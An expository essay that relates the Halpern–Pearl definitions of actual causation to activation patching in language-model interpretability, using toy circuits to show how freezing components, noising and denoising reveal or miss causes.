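# Freezing network components as contingencies in tests of actual causation

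## Background: actual causes, contingencies and frozen components

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have proposed some of its most influential formal definitions, beginning in 2001. Under these definitions, an event can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as long as the outcome depends on the event while certain other variables stay fixed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal parts, often use a similar procedure. They change one part of a network, hold other parts at values recorded from another run, and draw a causal conclusion from the output.

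Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the basic technique with an experiment on grammatical agreement. A language model receives the words "The manager" and gives "is" a higher score than "are". The experimenter runs the model on "The managers", records the output of one internal part, and then reruns the model on "The manager" with the recorded output replacing that part's original output. If "is" no longer scores higher than "are", the model's output depended on that part.

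Suppose that "is" keeps its lead because a part in a later layer, which contributed nothing in the untouched run, responds to the change and supplies the singular form. The experimenter then repeats the change while holding the later part at its value from the untouched run, and "are" comes out ahead. The early part therefore affects the winning word only when the later part is held fixed. Whether the early part was a cause of "is" depends on whether holding the later part fixed is legitimate.

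### Causes of particular events

General causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", are about kinds of events. A claim about an actual cause is about one occasion, such as the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. Both examples come from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015). The same distinction applies to language models. We can ask which parts of a model handle subject-verb agreement in general, or we can look for the actual cause of the model producing "is" after a particular prompt.

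Under a simple legal test, A is an actual cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. An event that passes this test with nothing else held fixed is a but-for cause.

The but-for test fails in a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause of the shattering, though it is plainly a cause. The literature calls this pattern preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as two routes that could each have sufficed, where one operates and prevents the other from operating. If both rocks had hit the bottle at the same time, this would be a case of overdetermination.

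One might repair the test by applying it under a contingency, meaning a setting of other variables. If Billy's throw is removed, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she does not, so her throw counts as a cause. But removing Suzy's throw instead makes Billy's throw a cause as well. The result therefore depends on which contingencies a definition permits, and according to *What caused what?* (2017), this is where accounts of actual causation differ.

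### Causal models and interventions

Halpern and Pearl state their conditions in terms of a structural causal model M. Factors outside the model determine its exogenous variables. The remaining variables are endogenous, and each has an equation that gives its value as a function of other variables. V is the set of endogenous variables, and a context u assigns a value to each exogenous variable. Halpern considers only acyclic models, where the variables have an order in which no variable affects an earlier one. The context then determines the value of every variable, because one can solve the equations in that order.

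An intervention X ← x replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The new value can affect variables that depend on X, but not variables that X depends on. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M and context u, and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] φ means that φ would be true there if X were set to x.

In *Causes and Explanations*, the journal paper that introduced the updated definition, Halpern and Pearl define causation only relative to a particular structural model and context. Someone who describes the same scene with different variables may therefore reach a different verdict about whether C causes E.

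### The three Halpern–Pearl definitions

Let X be one or more endogenous variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. In all three definitions, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions.

AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.

AC2: the outcome depends on X = x under a permitted contingency. Each definition has its own version of this condition.

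AC3 requires X to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of its variables satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without AC3, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

The original definition, of 2001, divides AC2 into two parts. For AC2(a), there must be a way to split V into disjoint sets Z and W, with X inside Z, and there must be values x′ and w such that

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

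In words, the outcome disappears if X changes to x′ while W sits at w. The values w may be ones that never occurred. For AC2(b), let z be the actual values of Z. Then for every subset Z′ of Z,

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ.

AC2(b) requires that the outcome occur when X is restored to its actual value and W is held at w, even if any of the other variables in Z are also restored to their actual values. *Causes and Explanations* (2013), the online first version of Halpern and Pearl's paper, presents AC2(b) as an attempt to counteract the "permissiveness" of AC2(a).

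The updated definition, of 2005, keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the other half. AC2(b-u) requires that for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z,

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ.

The outcome must now return even when only some of the variables in W take their contingency values.

An example about a prisoner shows why Halpern and Pearl made this change. The prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun: D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact, A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because the death depends on A in the contingency where B shoots and C does not. AC2(b-u) rules this out by requiring that the prisoner also die when C alone is set to 0 and B keeps its actual value of 0. He lives in that case, so A's loading is not a cause.

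The modified definition, of 2015, has a single condition, AC2(a-m). There must be a set W of endogenous variables and a value x′ such that, where w is the actual value of W, that is (M, u) ⊨ W = w,

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

Only X may be set to a non-actual value. Every other variable either responds to the change or stays frozen at its actual value. Halpern needs no counterpart to AC2(b), because setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing, and AC1 already guarantees the outcome. This also simplifies the prisoner case, because the contingency that made A a cause is ruled out: it relied on a shot that B never fired.

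Halpern calls the triple (W, w, x′) a witness, where W is the set of variables held fixed, w gives the values they are held at, and x′ is the alternative value of the candidate cause. A but-for cause has a witness with W empty and is a cause under all three definitions.

### Suzy and Billy worked through

With only three variables, for Suzy's throw (ST), Billy's throw (BT) and the shattering (BS), the story has the equation BS = ST ∨ BT. Nothing in this model distinguishes the two throwers. Halpern and Pearl add SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

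SH = ST; BH = BT ∧ ¬SH; BS = SH ∨ BH.

In the actual context both throw, so ST = BT = SH = BS = 1 and BH = 0.

If we set ST to 0 and freeze nothing, Suzy's rock no longer hits, BH rises to 1, and the bottle still shatters. If we also hold BH at its actual value of 0, neither rock hits and BS falls to 0. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause under the modified definition, with witness ({BH}, 0, 0). The scenario is odd, because Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and somehow does not hit it, but 0 is the value BH actually had.

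No such freeze shows that Billy's throw is a cause. If BT changes to 0, Suzy's rock still hits. Holding ST or SH at 1 keeps the bottle broken, and holding BH at 0 makes no difference.

The two older definitions give the same verdicts on both throwers for a different reason. Under them, the contingency BT = 0 shows that Suzy's throw is a cause. The corresponding contingency for Billy, ST = 0, satisfies AC2(a) but fails AC2(b), because the bottle stays whole if Billy throws, Suzy does not, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0.

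### Parts of causes

Freezing variables at their actual values does not always isolate a single event as the cause. Suppose that lightning strikes a forest (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1), and either would have been enough to start the fire: FF = L ∨ MD. Under the original and updated definitions, each event is a cause because the other can be set to 0. The modified definition forbids this because 0 is not the other event's actual value, so neither event is a cause by itself. The cause is the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1, and Halpern calls each conjunct part of a cause.

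Theorem 2.3 in Halpern's paper shows that if X = x is part of a cause under the modified definition, then it is a cause under both the original and the updated definitions. The proof converts a witness for the modified definition into one for the other two. If X₁ = x₁ and X₂ = x₂ together form a cause, with some set W held at its actual values, Halpern moves X₂ into the held set and fixes it at its alternative value, x₂′. Changing X₁ to x₁′ then removes the outcome, as AC2(a) requires. Restoring X₁ must bring the outcome back, because otherwise changing X₂ alone would have removed the outcome with X₁ held at its actual value, and the pair would not have been minimal. Halpern extends the argument to the further resets that AC2(b) and AC2(b-u) require.

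A cause under the older definitions need not be part of a cause under the modified one. Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. Both older definitions make A's position a cause of the light, because if B were at 1, the light would depend on A. The modified definition does not allow this change to B, so A alone is not a cause. A is not part of a larger cause either, because B and C are each but-for causes and AC3 excludes anything superfluous. A witness that keeps variables at their actual values therefore supports a stronger claim than a contingency that changes them.

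The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. Halpern adds a variable to the forest-fire model for a fire started by the match alone, O = ¬L ∧ MD, and rewrites the fire as FF = L ∨ O. In the actual context O = 0, and removing the lightning while holding O at 0 prevents the fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern considers this desirable because the added variable shows that the modeller cares whether the lightning was responsible. An analyst can therefore change the result by splitting one variable into two, which is easy in a neural network.

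### Hitchcock's path rule

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had already proposed freezing variables at their actual values in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001), which criticised David Lewis's theory that causation is a chain of counterfactual dependences. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. His survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, so Lewis's theory wrongly counts the boulder as a cause of his survival. The theory also misses Suzy's throw in the bottle story, which is a cause without any such chain of dependences.

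Hitchcock tests for causation along individual routes. A route from X to Z is a sequence of variables in which each appears in the equation for the next. A route is active if changing X changes Z when every variable that is on another route from X to Z, but not on this one, is frozen at its actual value. One event is a cause of another if an active route connects them in an appropriate model. Halpern restates the test as freezing every variable off the route, and observes that the additional freezing does not change the verdicts.

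Hitchcock illustrates the rule with a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee does not. The equations are S = ¬T and V = T ∨ S. The supervisor's inaction is an effect of the trainee's shot, so in ordinary counterfactual reasoning, removing that shot would make the supervisor shoot and the victim would still die. With S held at its actual value of 0, the victim's death depends on the trainee's shot, so the direct route is active.

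Any active route supplies a witness for the modified definition, because the off-path variables are held at their actual values, but a cause under the modified definition need not have an active route. In a counterexample of Halpern's, A = 1, B and C both copy A, and D = B ∨ C. Changing A to 0 changes D, so A = 1 is a but-for cause. But testing the route through B holds C at 1, which keeps D at 1, and the test of the route through C fails in the same way. Freezing everything off a single path can therefore miss a cause that acts along two sufficient paths. The modified definition avoids this because it allows the frozen set W to be empty.

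Hitchcock also proposed a weaker rule for overdetermination, which lets off-path variables take non-actual values as long as this does not change the values of the variables on the path. Halpern accepts that this rule would handle the counterexample, but he considers it closer to the original definition and subject to other problems.

The rule's verdicts depend on what counts as an "appropriate model". Hitchcock requires that a model entail no false counterfactuals, that it not treat two aspects of one event as cause and effect, and that it leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously. Suppose a model adds a variable for the boulder's presence a metre from the hiker's head. If we hold that variable fixed while supposing the boulder never fell, the route through the ducking becomes active. Hitchcock rejects the enlarged model because that situation is too far-fetched.

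### A transformer as a causal model

The transformer is the architecture behind most current language models. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector for each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, usually only earlier ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at each position separately. If e is the vector that represents the token at the start, the stream after the last layer is

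r = e + the outputs of all heads + the outputs of all MLPs.

A head first computes an attention pattern, a set of weights A_ij that determine how much position i receives from each position j and that sum to one over j. It then outputs the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is a vector computed from the stream at position j. Before a head or an MLP uses the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector by a number calculated from the vector itself. A final normalization follows the last layer, and the model converts the result into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation.

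A trained neural network closely fits the definition of an acyclic causal model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the prompt as the exogenous variable and the network's computation graph as, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output. The trained weights supply the equations. A context is a single prompt, and an intervention overwrites an internal value and lets the later layers recompute. Unlike someone studying why a bottle broke, the experimenter knows every equation exactly and can carry out any intervention.

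The experimenter still has to choose the variables. *Query Circuits* (2025) follows a common convention and treats each attention head or MLP as a node, with an edge wherever an earlier node's output feeds a later node. Other studies use neurons, whole layers, or features, which are learned directions in a layer's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. "Component" covers any part of the network that an experimenter treats as a variable, including an attention pattern or a normalization scale. If a whole head is one variable, its attention pattern and the vectors it moves can only change together. Treating the pattern as a separate variable lets the experimenter hold it fixed while the vectors change, which creates contingencies that the coarser model lacks.

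### Clean runs, corrupted runs and freezing

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations cached from a run on a different input. The method needs three forward passes, which are set out in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026). The clean run processes the prompt whose output we want to explain, such as "The manager". The corrupted run processes an altered prompt, such as "The managers", to provide alternative activation values. The patched run repeats the clean run but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, then recomputes the later layers.

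The usual score is a logit difference, here d = logit("is") − logit("are"). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits (the subgraphs of a network responsible for a behaviour), ranks components by how much patching them changes this score. Mueller and colleagues call this change the component's indirect effect, defined as the score in the normal run minus the score after the intervention. They warn that the substituted value matters a great deal, because corrupted activations, zeros and added noise can each identify different components.

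Noising means putting corrupted values into a clean run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the reverse procedure, denoising, in which the model processes the corrupted prompt while a chosen set of components receives its values from the clean run.

Experimenters patch a component with a new value to see what follows from the change. They use the same operation to freeze another component at a recorded value, so that it cannot respond to the change. In a noising experiment with clean freezing, the later part in the agreement example keeps its value from the clean run, whatever the patch does to its inputs.

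Contingencies are needed when patching a component has no effect. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* infers from an effect near zero that the component is not on a causal path. The same inference would wrongly imply that Suzy's throw is not on a causal path to the shattering. Earlier studies found two phenomena in language models that Mueller classifies as preemption: backup heads, which become influential after other heads are removed, and the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for a deleted one.

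### From a continuous score to an event

The Halpern–Pearl definitions require an outcome that either happens or does not, but a logit difference d is a number. Setting a threshold turns it into an event. For example, d > 0 is true exactly when "is" has a higher logit than "are".

An invented example shows what depends on the threshold. In the clean run, the early component contributes 3 and the later one contributes 0, so d = 3. When the early component is set to its corrupted value, it contributes −1. The later component then changes its contribution to 2, so d = 1 in the patched run. If the later component is frozen at its clean value, it contributes 0 and d = −1.

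If the outcome is defined as d > 0, the patch alone does not change it, and the early component is a cause only when the later one is frozen. But if the outcome is d ≥ 2, the patch alone removes it, so the early component is a but-for cause. If the outcome were exactly d = 3, every component that shifts the score at all would be a but-for cause. Hitchcock considered a related change to his rule, requiring the dependence to be "substantial", but left the choice to the reader because the change sacrifices precision.

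The raw score holds information that the threshold discards. In the example, the patch already moves d by 2 with nothing frozen, so a researcher who reports effect sizes would notice the early component. Mueller expects this in general, writing that simple ablation would reveal the component that acted but not its backup. That holds when the backup compensates only in part. If the later component had contributed 4, the patched run would have ended at d = 3 and shown no effect. Mueller also points out that researchers usually turn graded scores back into a yes-or-no graph by keeping the components above some cut-off and discarding the rest.

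### Reading a frozen run as a witness

The correspondence for a noising experiment with clean freezing is as follows.

| Halpern–Pearl term | Counterpart in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Context u | The clean prompt |
| X = x | The tested component at its clean value |
| x′ | The component's corrupted value |
| W and w | The frozen components and their clean values |
| Outcome φ | The logit difference exceeds the threshold |

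This match is an interpretation that still needs testing. Experimenters mostly describe their work as causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a component, and few claim to be applying a definition of actual causation. Some papers do draw on that literature. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), on circuit discovery with interacting components, cites Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified definition on the grounds that it avoids known problems with preemption and spurious causes. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* also uses the modified definition but lists several later rivals, including Sander Beckers's proposal that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

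*Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in interpretability papers, finds that activation patching assumes the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. This assumption usually goes unstated. Treating frozen components as contingencies therefore has some practical use, because freezing a suspected backup at its clean value enforces the assumption for that backup, while ordinary patching does not.

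In other respects, freezing experiments match the definition only loosely. AC2(a-m) requires only that some set W exist, whereas an experimenter picks one set and tests it. A successful test shows that the set is a witness, but a failed test doesn't rule out other witnesses, and a network with hundreds of components has too many sets to test them all. Halpern also supplements his definitions with a ranking of how normal a contingency is, which experimenters rarely have for internal states. Many published scores are averages over prompts, and an average can be high even if the component was not a cause on some of them. Finally, the modified definition requires components to be frozen at their actual values. Clean values are actual when the clean prompt is the context, but in a denoising run the context is the corrupted prompt, so freezing a component at its clean value puts it in a state that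 did not occur in that context.

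## Clean values or corrupted values: what each kind of freezing tests

To freeze a component, an experimenter has to choose which run to take its value from. This is normally the clean run in a noising experiment and the corrupted run in a denoising experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two directions in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Noising shows which activations the model needs to keep its behaviour, and denoising shows which are enough to restore it. They stress that neither result implies the other. The Halpern–Pearl conditions, which Heimersheim and Nanda do not use, explain the difference more exactly.

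### Noising and the modified definition

Let X be the tested component, with clean value x and corrupted value x′, and let φ be the event that the clean answer wins. If φ fails under [X ← x′, W ← w], where w are the clean values of W, the run satisfies AC2(a-m). When W is empty, as in plain noising, X = x is a but-for cause. AC1 holds because the clean run produced φ, and Halpern notes that AC3 holds automatically when the candidate cause is a single variable. One such run therefore makes X = x an actual cause under the modified definition and, by Theorem 2.3, under the two older definitions.

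An experimenter may freeze every component other than X, but freezing makes a difference only for components after X. Earlier components do not respond to a change in X, so they keep their clean values anyway.

The corrupted prompt limits what any such test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components whose values depend on which leader is named, but not components that encode that the answer should be a country. A component of the second kind has the same value in both runs, so x′ = x and no choice of W can reveal its role, though a different corrupted prompt might.

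### Denoising under two readings

Suppose a researcher runs a denoising experiment to explain the clean output. The context is then the clean prompt, and the corrupted run has to be treated as a contingency. One way to do this is to count the input token vectors as variables and put them in W at their corrupted values. The ordinary corrupted run is then [X ← x′, W ← w], and it satisfies AC2(a) because φ fails in it. But the same run satisfies AC2(a) for every component that differs between the prompts, so only the restored run, [X ← x, W ← w], gives evidence about X in particular. If φ returns in that run, the researcher has confirmed one instance of AC2(b), the one where no other variable is set back to its clean value.

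The remaining instances, in which other variables return to their clean values, stay unchecked. With m variables outside W (not counting X) and n inside it, the original definition has 2^m combinations to consider and the updated one has 2^(m+n). The modified definition excludes the contingency because the values w never occurred on the clean prompt. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* explains that without this restriction, a variable could count as a cause only because of a constructed contingency that never happened.

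If the researcher instead wants to explain the corrupted output, the context is the corrupted prompt, the outcome is that the clean answer loses, and X has the actual value x′ and the alternative value x. Restoring X is then a but-for test, and any component frozen at its corrupted value is frozen at its actual value. A success satisfies AC2(a-m) and shows that X = x′ was an actual cause of the model's answer on the corrupted prompt. Denoising is therefore noising with the prompts swapped, and it gives equally strong evidence about a different event. The risk is inferring that X's clean value caused the success from evidence that X's corrupted value caused the failure.

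That move is safe in some circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies both word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains everything the earlier parts computed. The output depends on the prompt only through this neuron, so resetting other variables to their clean values cannot undo the restoration, and every instance of AC2(b-u) holds. Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful restoration finds a cross-section of the circuit.

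Denoising can also produce false positives when the score is a logit difference. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit. A patch that only damages the model will lower that logit and so raise the difference, which can look like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit separately.

### OR and AND

The next four circuits are hypothetical and use binary variables. In the first two, inputs A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt, and D is the outcome.

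| A | B | D = A ∨ B | D = A ∧ B | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A noised, or B restored |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B noised, or A restored |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted |

With only two inputs, noising one produces the same state as denoising the other. Noising compares that state with the clean run, while denoising compares it with the corrupted run. In the OR circuit, the output in the middle rows matches the clean run but not the corrupted run, so noising shows no effect for either input and denoising shows an effect for both. In the AND circuit, the results are reversed.

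The OR circuit has the same equation as the forest fire, so under the modified definition each input is only part of a cause. Noising one input at a time correctly shows that neither is a cause by itself, but a researcher who then drops both from the circuit loses the whole cause, which noising them together would have revealed. Restoring A with B held at 0 reproduces the contingency that makes A a cause under the older definitions. This contingency also satisfies AC2(b-u), because D stays at 1 if B returns to 1.

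In the AND circuit, each input is a but-for cause of D = 1, and noising finds both. Denoising one input at a time misses both, although they are causes under all three definitions. The circuit acts as an OR for corrupted values, since D is 0 if either input is 0, so restoring A while B stays at 0 leaves D at 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures in transformers where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where components are redundant, as with backup heads. Because backups tend to be imperfect, Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising usually still reveals the original component, though with a weaker effect. They cite the study that named the Hydra effect, in which later layers made up for about 70% of a lost contribution.

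An input to an OR equation is not always an ordinary cause. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives, since survival requires only an antidote or the absence of poison. The older definitions make the antidote a cause of survival, because it would have been decisive if there had been poison. Most people disagree, and under the modified definition the antidote is only part of a cause. Denoising can create the same situation if the corrupted prompt introduces a problem that the clean prompt lacked. For example, a component that blocks a misleading name could restore the right answer on a corrupted prompt containing that name, even though it had nothing to block on the clean prompt.

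Many components in a transformer add to the score, and the threshold determines whether their sum behaves like AND or OR. In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause, as in the AND circuit. If 50 kilograms is enough, neither is a cause alone under the modified definition, as in the OR circuit. If it takes 80 kilograms, only the larger polluter is a cause under that definition. If the amounts were contributions to a logit difference, with corrupted values of zero, noising and denoising would both identify only the larger contributor at a threshold of 80.

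### One source with two copies

The third circuit is Halpern's counterexample to Hitchcock's path rule. B and C both copy A, and D = B ∨ C.

| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A noised, nothing frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A noised, C frozen clean | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A noised, B frozen clean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A noised, C frozen corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clean, C frozen corrupted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

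The second row shows that A is a but-for cause, and the next two show that both single-path tests fail. Each test correctly shows that one route was not needed while the other still worked. But a researcher who concludes from the two failures that A is not a cause is wrong under all three definitions.

When C is frozen at its corrupted value, 0, D follows A through B, as the last two rows show. This contingency also passes AC2(b-u), since returning C to 1 cannot turn D off. The modified definition does not accept it as a witness but still counts A as a cause, because an empty W is enough. Path patching, which intervenes on individual edges of the network, involves the same choice of frozen values.

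### A gate that was closed in the clean run

The fourth circuit is the prisoner example, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In the clean run, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots. The corrupted prompt reverses all three values.

| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A noised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B noised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
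| A restored | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C restored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noising correctly identifies only C as a cause, since C fired the only shot. Denoising identifies both C and A. Restoring A succeeds because the corrupted prompt sets B to 1, which opens a route that was closed in the clean run.

The restored run is the contingency that made A a cause under the original definition. AC2(b-u) rejects it because D fails when B returns to 0, and the modified definition does not allow it, so A is a spurious cause under the updated and modified definitions. The same run is still a sound explanation of the corrupted output, because A = 0 was a but-for cause of D = 0 on the corrupted prompt.

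Something similar could happen with an attention head. Suppose A is information stored at one position in the text and B is whether a later head attends to that position. If the head attends to the position on the corrupted prompt but not on the clean one, restoring the information may restore the answer by a route the model did not use on the clean prompt.

One more run reveals the error in the toy circuit. After successfully restoring A, the experimenter also restores B and checks whether D persists. When the other input returns to its clean value, the outcome persists in the OR circuit but not in the gated circuit. Passing one such check is weaker than satisfying AC2(b-u), which covers every subset.

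### What a negative result leaves open

A successful test with clean freezing shows that the tested component is an actual cause, but a failed test rules out only the chosen W, and only for the alternative value x′ that the corrupted prompt supplied. Freezing more components can make the test more or less sensitive. In the Suzy and Billy story, freezing "Billy's rock hits" at 0 reveals that Suzy's throw is a cause, whereas in the two-copies circuit, freezing one copy at 1 hides the influence of A.

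The number of possible sets grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head in the tenth layer has 24 heads in the layers after it, which gives 2^24, or nearly 17 million, sets of heads to freeze, even without counting the MLPs.

Halpern's results on computational complexity show the same asymmetry. Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete. Checking a suitable witness is quick, taking one forward pass in a neural network, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is harder under the original and updated definitions because, after finding a promising contingency, one also has to check all the subsets in AC2(b) or AC2(b-u). That extra requirement is why a successful denoising run does not prove a claim about the clean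 output in the way that a successful noising run does.

After a negative result, experimenters can either patch several components together or freeze a suspected backup and patch the original component again. According to *Slaying the Hydra*, patching a set that contains both a component and its backup exposes their joint effect, and so does pinning the backup "as a witness" when it is outside the set. Experimenters can also test every subset of a small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families and concludes that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role. In that study, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

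### Mueller's argument about missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argued in 2024 that these problems bias interpretability research in predictable ways. His main case of a missed cause is overdetermination, as in the OR circuit. Suppose either of two neurons can raise a third to the level that triggers some behaviour, and both together hardly raise it further. Ablating either one alone then has almost no effect, so a search over single neurons misses both. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. The two neurons might look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied data could distinguish them.

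Mueller considers preemption easier to investigate than overdetermination. A researcher who has found the active component can ablate it and see which backup takes over, but simultaneous causes offer no such starting point. He therefore supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, and extends it beyond pairs of matched prompts. A component would enter the causal graph if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour.

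This rule counts both inputs as causes in the OR circuit and in the AND circuit. It also counts A as a cause in the gated circuit, although A contributed nothing to the clean outcome under the updated and modified definitions. Testing in both directions finds more causes but also some spurious ones. The extra restorations that AC2(b-u) requires are one way to remove them.

Mueller's second argument is that the output may not depend on A even if B depends on A and the output depends on B, as in the case of the hiker and the boulder. A neuron might likewise activate a useful component and, by another route, something that cancels its effect. Mueller cites a sufficient condition from Halpern's later work for the output to depend on A in such a chain: every value of B must result from some value of A, and B must lie on every path from A to the output. He doubts that individual neurons or heads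 often meet this condition, because each one has many inputs and the number of paths around it multiplies with every layer. The whole residual stream after a layer would lie on every path, but it is difficult to interpret.

Mueller illustrated the consequences with Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which contained a feature in layer 3 that represented succession. Nothing in the circuit explained how that feature arose, because the researchers had kept only components that affected the final output. Mueller used the same method but measured the activation of the succession feature instead of the output. He found features for particular numbers, which fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. In Halpern–Pearl terms, he had changed φ. A component can be an actual cause of "the succession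 feature is active" without being a cause of "4 is the top prediction". The new graph also included features that responded to numbered citations, which may have reflected the particular texts in the sample rather than the general mechanism.

Mueller considers the objection that missing some causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that the missed causes are unlikely to be random, since models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. He answers the objection that neural networks are continuous by arguing that transitivity can fail for effect sizes too, because A can strongly affect B, and B the output, while A has almost no effect on the output. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add, so each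 one remains measurable.

### Sorting components by the direction that finds them

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the differences between noising and denoising to classify edges by logic gate. They built one circuit by noising and another by denoising, with the same number of edges in each. They classified an edge as part of an AND gate if only noising found it and as part of an OR gate if only denoising did. Edges in both circuits belonged to what they called an ADDER gate, where the inputs contribute independently.

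They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three existing circuit-finding methods. Circuits that combined both directions were more complete than noising circuits of the same size, meaning that removing them hurt the model's performance more. They reproduced the model's behaviour about as well and varied less across random seeds. Most OR gates connected components with the same function, while AND gates usually connected components with different functions.

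This is suggestive but incomplete evidence of overdetermination. Chen and colleagues report that removing one edge of an OR gate barely changed the output, but they had chosen these edges because noising did not find them, so the result largely follows from the selection. They also acknowledge that the benefits of their circuits are mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones.

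The classification also assumes that every input to a gate is 1 in the clean run. Two later papers state this assumption explicitly. They are *CLUE* (2025), which uses the gates to find which parts of a model to edit to make it forget something, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026). The gated circuit violates this assumption because B is 0 in the clean run. The method would label A as an OR input because only denoising finds it, label C as an ADDER input, and leave B out. An edge that only denoising finds may therefore be a redundant cause or an idle part of a gate that the corrupted prompt opened.

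Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the disagreement a numerical form. Mueller is one of the authors. Let Y be a score such as the logit difference. For a component M, the effect of noising is Y(clean) − Y(clean with M corrupted), and the effect of denoising is Y(corrupted with M restored) − Y(corrupted). The first minus the second is the interaction:

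INT = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted with M restored) − Y(clean with M corrupted) + Y(corrupted).

INT measures how much the effect of M depends on the state of the rest of the network. The formula gives these values for the toy circuits, with D as the score.

| Circuit and component | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, either input | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND, either input | 1 | 0 | +1 |
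| Two copies, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gated, A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Gated, C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

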